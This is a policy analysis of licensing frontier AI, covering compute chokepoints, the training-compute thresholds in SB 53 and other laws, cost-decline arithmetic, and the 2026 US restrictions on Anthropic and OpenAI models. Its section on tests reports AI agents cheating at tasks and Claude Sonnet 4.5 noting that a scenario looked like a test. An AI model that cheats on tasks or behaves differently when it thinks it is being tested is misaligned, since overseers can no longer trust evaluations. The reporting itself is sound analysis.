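The chips have one of the narrowest supply chains in any industry. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), uses these machines and makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the largest share of those chips, and Google, Amazon and AMD design others.

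Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can regulate computing power more easily than data or algorithms, because officials can detect it, measure it and block access to it. The chip supply chain has most of the features of a good chokepoint. Developers can't do without the chips, and a new supplier would need many years and billions of dollars to enter the market.

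A large training run is also hard to hide from a government that is looking for it. A developer with 30,000 H100s would need a little over three months for 10²⁶ operations. Each chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, uses about as much electricity as an average American home. The electricity company would therefore know about the building, even if it didn't know what was inside, and the chip supplier would have invoices for the chips.

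These records show who could train a large model, but not who is training one. The world has millions of AI chips, and 30,000 is less than 1 percent of them. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together own around a third of the total, but they use much of that for cloud customers and for jobs such as recommending videos. To find a training run, a regulator would need the cloud companies' records of what each customer rented. Uranium accounting doesn't transfer well either, because a chip isn't used up and can start a forbidden job after finishing a permitted one.

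Some chips also get past the controls. Grunewald and Fist (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate of 140,000 would be enough for four such runs at once. Huawei also designs substitute AI chips that Chinese foundries make on older machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it hadn't yet produced working chips.

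### Laws that draw the line at 10²⁶

Several laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), those in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, so they are not licensing laws. But a licensing law would need a similar way to decide who must apply.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) by the developer. The strictest duties apply only to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before. According to Maldonado, New York adopted California's language in March 2026 and Illinois matches it. The European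 Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, though a developer can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records. California counts operations broadly, but its method doesn't put these models above 10²⁶ because Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

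"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and one reply to that post suggests that Anthropic's largest models did use more. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's law. But developers must publish a report before release only for frontier models, so Anthropic wouldn't have to publish one for its smaller models, however capable they are.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has been proposing to lower the training compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do. He also says an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share models, had already fallen outside the rules because they relied on the 10²⁶ threshold.

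Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions a worry that companies will deliberately stay just under the threshold. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that a company can stay under it without trying, and without giving up much capability.

Another gap concerns *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. SB 53 counts the computing a developer uses on its own model but doesn't mention the computing that went into the stronger one. A distilled model could therefore count as small even if it has much of the stronger model's ability. New York's law originally covered distilled models separately, but the 2026 amendments removed that coverage.

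The European law is more flexible. The Commission can change the threshold and designate smaller models case by case, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. Designation catches an efficient model, but only after officials notice what it can do.

Regulators could instead use *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published this figure for their models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls it an excellent research tool but notes that it does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

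Pretraining loss can also fall without a matching gain in capability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Capability measures haven't sped up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital, and researchers don't agree on why.

### How quickly others catch up

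Someone who wants last year's AI capability may be able to download a model instead of training one. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can copy and run the models. Goldstein and Salib say that open-weight developers consistently offer models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, using an index of many benchmarks. Both figures may understate the lag, since developers can train models to do well on well-known tests. Even so, a regulator that could control only the leading companies would probably have less than a year before similar capabilities became free to download.

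Distillation may shorten the lag. The September 2026 American advisory accused the six Chinese companies of using it to copy American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The technique is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quotes an American official who considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, and two people familiar with the Chinese developers who consider it one reason among several. Distillation is also hard to police. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges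 with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user might reach in a few months.

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why the leading developers may stay ahead even as training becomes more efficient. Greater efficiency lets more developers afford a given capability, which the paper calls the access effect, but it also lets the leaders build something better, the performance effect. If efficiency triples, a company with $10 million can train a model that used to cost $30 million, while a company with a hundred times as much money, $1 billion, can train one that would have cost $3 billion.

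One argument is that the largest developers will probably discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments some time to prepare before those capabilities spread. This is persuasive as long as those developers keep spending more than everyone else. It also means that a licence covering only frontier models can work well for those models while doing nothing about less advanced ones.

### From $1 billion to $1 million

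How much time governments would have depends on how fast training costs fall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates closer to three or four times less.

Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today. Efficiency would have to improve 1,000-fold for the cost to fall to $1 million. That takes about 3.9 years if efficiency improves sixfold a year (ln(1,000)/ln(6)), or about 6.3 years if it improves threefold a year (ln(1,000)/ln(3)).

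| Years from now | Cost at sixfold a year | Cost at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $167 million | $333 million |
| 2 | $28 million | $111 million |
| 3 | $4.6 million | $37 million |
| 4 | $770,000 | $12 million |

The true rate of algorithmic progress could be higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for tenfold a year or more. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, considers 16-fold to 26-fold reasonable, if perhaps slightly high. A thousandfold gain would take three years at tenfold a year and about two and a half at 16-fold. Cheaper chips would shorten all of these times.

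Two other things could slow the fall. A follower can't use an improvement that a leading company keeps secret until someone else discovers it. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones, so a developer with $1 million may not get the full benefit.

The same arithmetic applies to legal thresholds. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months if the requirement falls sixfold a year, or 25 months if it falls threefold. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would therefore keep that capability covered for only one or two more years. After a thousandfold improvement, a run that once needed 30,000 chips for three months would need 30, which fit in four ordinary servers and use too little power for an electricity company to notice.

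Training costs are different from the cost of using a model. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that what users pay to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The 13-fold figure helps predict how many people will be able to afford a capability, while the sixfold figure helps predict how many companies will be able to create it. Using 13-fold in the training calculation would give 2.7 years, which is too short if Ho and colleagues are right.

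### What tests can show

Tests can often prove that a model has an ability, for example by having it break into a realistic practice network. Proving that it lacks an ability is much harder, because a better prompt, a new tool or more training may bring the ability out.

Testers can also measure some dangers fairly directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an experiment in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model's help and some without. The experiment resembles a drug trial and needs a similar number of people. If the model's help raised the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. The developer might have replaced the model by the time they finished.

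Evaluations can rank models too. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheated at tasks in 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference between the models, but the exact rates depend on the scenarios Gray Swan chose, and customers use these models for thousands of other things.

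Even a model with a perfect score could fail many times in use. By the rule of three, a model that never cheats in 1,000 test runs might still cheat 0.3 percent of the time. If customers gave it 100 million similar tasks a day, it could cheat on 300,000 of them.

A model may also behave differently in a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Anthropic's testers found in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test. Nobody had to program this, which makes it harder to rule out than a cheating device in a car. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations weren't on track to play the role governments and companies expected of them.

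Frequent updates also make frontier AI harder to license. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" frontier model, but large developers decide for themselves which changes are substantial and explain how in their safety frameworks. An aircraft manufacturer would need the FAA to agree with that decision.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed technical rules. They recommend management-based rules, which Coglianese's earlier framework with Lazer also recommends when firms differ and harm is expensive to measure. Their case is strongest for AI as a whole, which includes medical scanners, hiring tools and self-driving cars. Frontier models are more alike, since a few companies build them in much the same stages, but customers use them in many different ways.

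Management rules work only if someone checks the firms' work. A 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven leading developers reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to biological or cyber terrorism. Illinois requires outside evaluation, while California only requires developers to disclose how much they used it. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff. That would resemble bank supervision more than a test before approval, and it would also cover models that a company uses internally and never sells.

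### Two scores for one technology

The table uses the scoring from the six-industry comparison, including the fifth feature that explained banking. The right-hand column shows the scores if someone has published the weights of a model as good as last year's best.

| Feature | Today's frontier | Last year's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms, costly entry | 2: a handful of leaders spending billions | 0: anyone can download it, and many companies could train it |
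| Physical things to find | 1: chips that officials can count, but whose use they can't see | 0: a few rented servers |
| Slow to copy | 1: secret weights, but rivals catch up within months | 0: free copies |
| Testable before approval | 0: tests can reveal some dangers but can't establish safety | 1: a year of use shows the common failures, though users can modify their copies |
| Dependence on the state or other careful institutions | 1: chip suppliers and cloud companies, but no equivalent of a pharmacist | 0: none |
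| Total | 5 | 1 |

On the same five features, new medicines score 7, banks 4, e-cigarettes 3 and encryption 2. Frontier AI scores between medicines and banks, and last year's capability scores below encryption. A one-point difference means little, but frontier AI and last year's capability are as far apart as airliners and banks.

A regulator would also face different problems in each column. It could find every frontier developer in its own country and station examiners there, but it would have trouble judging whether a model was safe. With last year's capability, it would have better evidence about safety but no way to find everyone who had a copy or make them stop using it. The same model moves from the left column to the right, possibly within a year, so a regulator that took 12 months to judge an application might finish when it could no longer enforce its decision.

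## The dispute over licensing frontier AI

The best-known case for licensing frontier AI is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It proposed that developers of the most dangerous general-purpose models should need a government licence to release them widely, and perhaps to build them at all. Its 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

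### The case for a licence

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", a 2023 paper, gave three reasons why frontier AI might need its own rules. A model may have dangerous abilities that nobody expected, its developer has trouble preventing misuse once the public can use it, and other people soon copy or imitate it. In February 2023, for example, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Stanford researchers then trained LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model, producing a rough imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600.

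Anderljung and colleagues cited air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as precedents for licensing frontier AI, because companies in those industries already need permission to operate. But they thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified. In their view, licensing would be warranted only if models began to threaten public safety on a large scale and weaker rules seemed inadequate.

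A licence to release a model would work much like drug approval. The developer would test whether the model had dangerous abilities and whether it reliably did what its users intended, and outside experts would check the results. The level of risk would determine whether the developer could release the model freely, only with safeguards, or not at all.

The argument for licensing development as well is that a model can do harm before its release. Thieves might steal it, or the company might use it internally without selling it. There are precedents for regulating at this stage. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate to fly, and most Americans who keep certain dangerous microbes or toxins must register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections. Similarly, an AI developer might have to show that it could protect a model from theft before training it.

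Anderljung and colleagues also said a government would first need better safety tests than existed in 2023 and enough expert staff to avoid depending on the companies' judgement. They worried that rules written too early would lock in bad practices, and suggested subsidies to help small developers comply.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objections

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that licensing would fail as training gets cheaper, because more people could afford it and the malicious ones would ignore the licence requirement. The government would then have to watch the world's data centres ever more closely. They also argued that licensing would give a few large companies even more power.

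Their premise about costs has held up very well. They noted that training an image-recognition program to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 times cheaper each year. Recent estimates for language models are that training becomes three to six times cheaper each year. They also estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, cost less than $1 million to train. Training took 384 chips running for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, which would have cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million at the hourly prices they found, before any bulk discount.

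The next premise is that capable developers will become too numerous to police. This is true for old capabilities, since many companies could now train a model as good as GPT-4, but so far not for new ones, because only a handful can keep up with the leaders' spending. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would gain "a few years" at most.

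They also argued that enforcement would require extraordinary powers unless every capable developer complied voluntarily. This seems too pessimistic about frontier AI. A government can find the largest developers through records of chips, electricity and cloud computing, and in June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department was enough to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The argument looks correct for last year's capabilities, because an inspector would have to search ordinary server rooms and people's own computers to find 30 rented chips or a downloaded file.

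The effect of licensing on market concentration is harder to check. The American frontier AI market is concentrated even without licensing. China has required companies to pass a security review and register before offering generative AI to the public since August 2023, and more than 300 services had registered by early 2025. That requirement didn't leave China with only a few developers, but its reviewers focus on political and other illegal content, which is easier to test for than catastrophic risk.

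The effect on competition probably depends on which models need a licence. Suppose, as before, that customers spend $100 billion on frontier models and each developer must spend $10 billion to compete, so the market supports three firms. Adding a $100 million licence would still leave three firms. But if customers spend $1 billion on older models and each developer must spend $5 million to compete, the same licence would cut the number of firms from 14 to three. A government that wants to preserve competition should therefore exempt older models, as Anderljung and colleagues recommend.

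Narayanan and Kapoor had further reasons to fear concentration. If thousands of apps use the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit them all. A job applicant might be rejected everywhere because every employer uses the same screening software. The companies behind the most popular chatbots would influence what people believe and what they feel free to discuss. These are good reasons to want several suppliers, but they apply equally if the market becomes concentrated without licensing.

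Critics said the lobbying for licences was itself regulatory capture. That suspicion was reasonable in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just urged the Senate to create a licensing agency. But in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He would have had little reason to change his mind if he had wanted licensing mainly to keep competitors out, though he may have been adapting to a new administration.

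### How much time a moving threshold buys

Supporters of licensing can keep the number of applicants from growing indefinitely by requiring licences only for frontier models. For example, the requirement could cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much computing as the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expected about 15 models a year to meet that threshold. If the government spent 30 days examining each, it would have only one or two under examination at a time.

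The disadvantage is that the scheme soon stops covering a given capability. Suppose the largest training run grows fourfold a year, while developers need six times less computing each year to reach the same capability. A capability that needs the largest run today will need only 1/24 of the computing used in the largest run a year from now. It falls below the one-tenth threshold after ln(10)/ln(24) years, or about nine months. Even if the largest run stopped growing, this would take only about 15 months, so "a few years" looks like an overestimate.

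Nine months could still be valuable if people used the time to prepare. When a new model is very good at finding security flaws, its developer can give it first to the people who maintain important software, so they can fix the flaws before attackers have a similar model. According to Just Security, the June 2026 executive order on AI set up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work on such flaws together. Other defences take longer, and laboratories could hardly replace all their old DNA synthesis machines in nine months.

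### Is the model the right thing to license?

Guha and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether regulating AI models would do much to reduce the harms people fear. They recall the alarm over synthetic biology in 2010, when scientists announced a cell with a synthetic genome. Congress held a hearing and commentators imagined amateurs making plagues at home, but the amateurs were mostly just learning the basics.

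Guha and colleagues see a similar risk of overreaction to AI and biological weapons. In a 2023 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots suggested four possible pandemic pathogens in an hour to students with no scientific training, and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. Guha's team found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. If a chatbot adds little to what a search engine provides, governments might do better to regulate laboratories and suppliers of biological materials.

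That was a strong argument in 2024, but models have improved a lot since. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. Controls on DNA suppliers are still worth having, especially because they also work against someone using an unlicensed model.

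Critics' institutional objections to licensing have lasted better than their other objections. Critics ask which agency would be in charge, how it would keep its scope from expanding, and which standards it would apply when experts don't agree on any. A regulator's aims may also conflict. For example, a developer that keeps records of every conversation can detect misuse more easily, but its customers lose privacy.

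A licence covering only frontier models and a short list of catastrophic dangers would reduce the problem of scope, but it would still need a standard for each danger.

### Supervising companies instead of approving models

Because the standards are weak and the models change often, some people would prefer supervision modeled on banking. The legal scholar Peter Wills has proposed supervisors who could delay a frontier model's release, require changes to the model, or order the company to withdraw it.

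Large American banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Supervisors can also demand internal documents, attend meetings and question staff. They mostly check whether the bank has a sound process for managing its own risks, and examine the underlying data when something looks wrong. Supervisors of an AI company would see a model months before its release. They could read the company's safety tests and the logs of its internal models, and repeat any test whose result surprised them.

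This would be cheap relative to the industry. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Assigning 20 people to each of the six companies in the White House's AI accord would take 120 people. Even at $500,000 each, they would cost $60 million a year, less than 1 percent of what Anthropic alone spends on computing in a quarter.

Supervisors have a lot of discretion and spend their days with the people they supervise, so they may come to see things as the company does, or hope to work there. The temptation of a job would be unusually strong in AI because the companies pay so well. Bank supervisors also have agreed measures of risk, such as a bank's capital relative to its loans, but nobody has an equivalent for frontier AI.

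Koonin objects that AI developers don't depend on the state the way banks do. He says a developer that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across several countries, or publish its models. A domestic supervisor would also have no power over the many foreign developers.

Moving abroad would be harder than Koonin implies. The company would need another country with enough chips and electricity, and would have to persuade its researchers to follow. It would also have to take its models, which the Commerce Department could treat as an export. Publishing a model takes minutes, but the company would be giving away its main product. Koonin's argument about foreign developers is stronger.

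He thinks continuous contact, confidential disclosure and the power to require fixes would all be useful forms of supervision, provided that governments don't mistake them for control over AI development worldwide. He prefers them to approval before release, which he says wrongly implies that governments can stop a model.

Another model from finance is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Almost all brokers who deal with the public have to join. FINRA examines and fines them, and monitors trading automatically. It answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. A similar body for AI could pay higher salaries than a government agency and revise its rules faster.

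But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without much harm to its budget or to investors. A body with six AI companies as members would depend heavily on each of them, and those companies might write rules that kept out a seventh. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is a closer comparison because it has few members. American nuclear operators founded it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island because they feared that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. It reviews its members' plants, and the NRC has the power to shut one down. An AI body would probably need a government regulator with similar powers behind it.

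A government could also base its rules on the company instead of the model. Anderljung and colleagues mention this option in a footnote. In 2025, the former White House adviser Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan developed it further, suggesting that features such as a company's spending on AI research determine whether the rules cover it.

Such a rule would cover Anthropic's capable models that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as well as any it used only internally. It would not cover a small company that cheaply distilled a dangerous model from a larger model's answers. A regulator might also never dare to revoke the licence of one of only three leading developers, so it would need a milder penalty, such as suspending a single model.

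### What the US government did in 2026

No American statute requires a licence to release an AI model. But in 2026 the Trump administration used other means to control when two leading companies could release theirs.

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than earlier ones. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, but within weeks the government was deciding who could use particular models.

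| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign person can use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic turns both off for everyone |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic's two models return |
| 8 July | News breaks that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad release |
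| Early August | The administration finishes its voluntary framework but doesn't publish it |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House's AI accord |
| 3 December | The six companies agree on deadlines |

According to Fortune (2026), the June directive covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled the models worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. Older Claude models stayed available.

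OpenAI complied with the government's request two weeks later but said this kind of access process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI must have known what had just happened to Anthropic. If so, the directive also influenced OpenAI, which had never received one.

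The September accord is closer to self-regulation. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

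The White House says the controls should ensure that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is sensible to audit, but the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, and each company hires its own. In the Gujarat experiment, pollution auditors reported much more honestly when the factories neither chose nor paid them. The White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and that would be an opportunity to change how companies choose their auditors.

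### What the government could reach

These events are good evidence that the American government can find and stop the leading domestic developers. Anthropic withdrew its models the same day. It could do so because Fable and Mythos ran on computers it controlled, and customers had no copies. Officials who tried to restrict encryption in the 1990s lacked that advantage once a program was public.

Both restrictions were brief, however. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and about 12 days passed between GPT-5.6's limited release and its clearance. A company that tolerates a delay of two or three weeks may still fight a year-long ban.

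The events provide much less evidence about whether officials can judge a model's safety. The directive followed a report that someone could bypass the safeguards that kept Fable from helping with certain hacking tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government hadn't given it detailed written evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. The report apparently came from Amazon, and the decision wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The officials may have been right about the danger, but outsiders can't check.

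None of this affected foreign developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the August framework excludes open models, and quotes a consultant who says it was never the right tool for advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. RANE warns that restricting American models could slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies sell theirs. A two-week delay probably does little such harm. But foreign customers lost Fable without notice, and some may now prefer a model that the US government can't turn off.

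American open-weight models would also be difficult to license. Khawam thinks export controls can still work after a developer has published the weights, if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Chip suppliers and the cloud companies that host large models are plausible chokepoints, but controls on them would not stop someone from running a small model at home.

The government would have to act before a model's weights are published, and the Constitution may not allow that. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build free-speech protections into any licence. The courts that protected encryption code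 did so partly because programmers read code to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way, so a court might treat them differently.

### Licensing without published rules

In October, Conner (2026) described the administration's system as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare. He also wrote the similar analysis for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, so the two aren't independent. But critics on the right had reached the same conclusion months earlier. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, argued that the June order was really creating an involuntary approval system. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, he wrote that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right.

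The description fits the effect, because for some weeks two companies couldn't offer their best models to the public without the government's agreement. But under an ordinary safety licence, applicants know what evidence they need and can challenge a refusal. Transformer calls the June action the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after customers had begun to rely on the model.

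Publishing the framework would have answered some of this criticism. But in August, Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had shown it only to selected companies. A month later, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). By mid-October it was still secret, and Conner could not establish which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether developers could also share their models with other governments.

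It is reasonable for the government to keep its exact hacking tests secret, because developers could train models to pass published tests and attackers might learn from them. But it could still say which models it covers, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal. One critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called it "egregious" to classify the details, since most employees at the AI companies have no security clearance and so can't find out how the system works. New developers also can't prepare for rules they aren't allowed to read, which gives established companies the kind of advantage that Narayanan and Kapoor feared from a formal licence.

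Secret rules also make favouritism easier. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives only one party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or who delays a company that competes with one of his family's investments. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the June directive was about safety or meant to punish the company. The think tank accepts that the directive may have been legitimate.

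In 2026 critics mostly worried that the government would use its power over releases to control the companies. The more usual worry is regulatory capture, in which companies control the regulator. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would help with both problems, because they make it easier to see when an official has favoured or punished someone.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security argued in its analysis of the June order that courts would quickly block a permit system for AI models unless it had plausible backing in a statute. The Commerce Department relied on export-control law, which Congress did not write with AI permits in mind, and lawyers have questioned whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export. A company that sued might therefore win.

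In the Center for American Progress article, Conner proposes that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose each use, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. A time limit would suit frontier models because restricting one achieves little once other developers have caught up.
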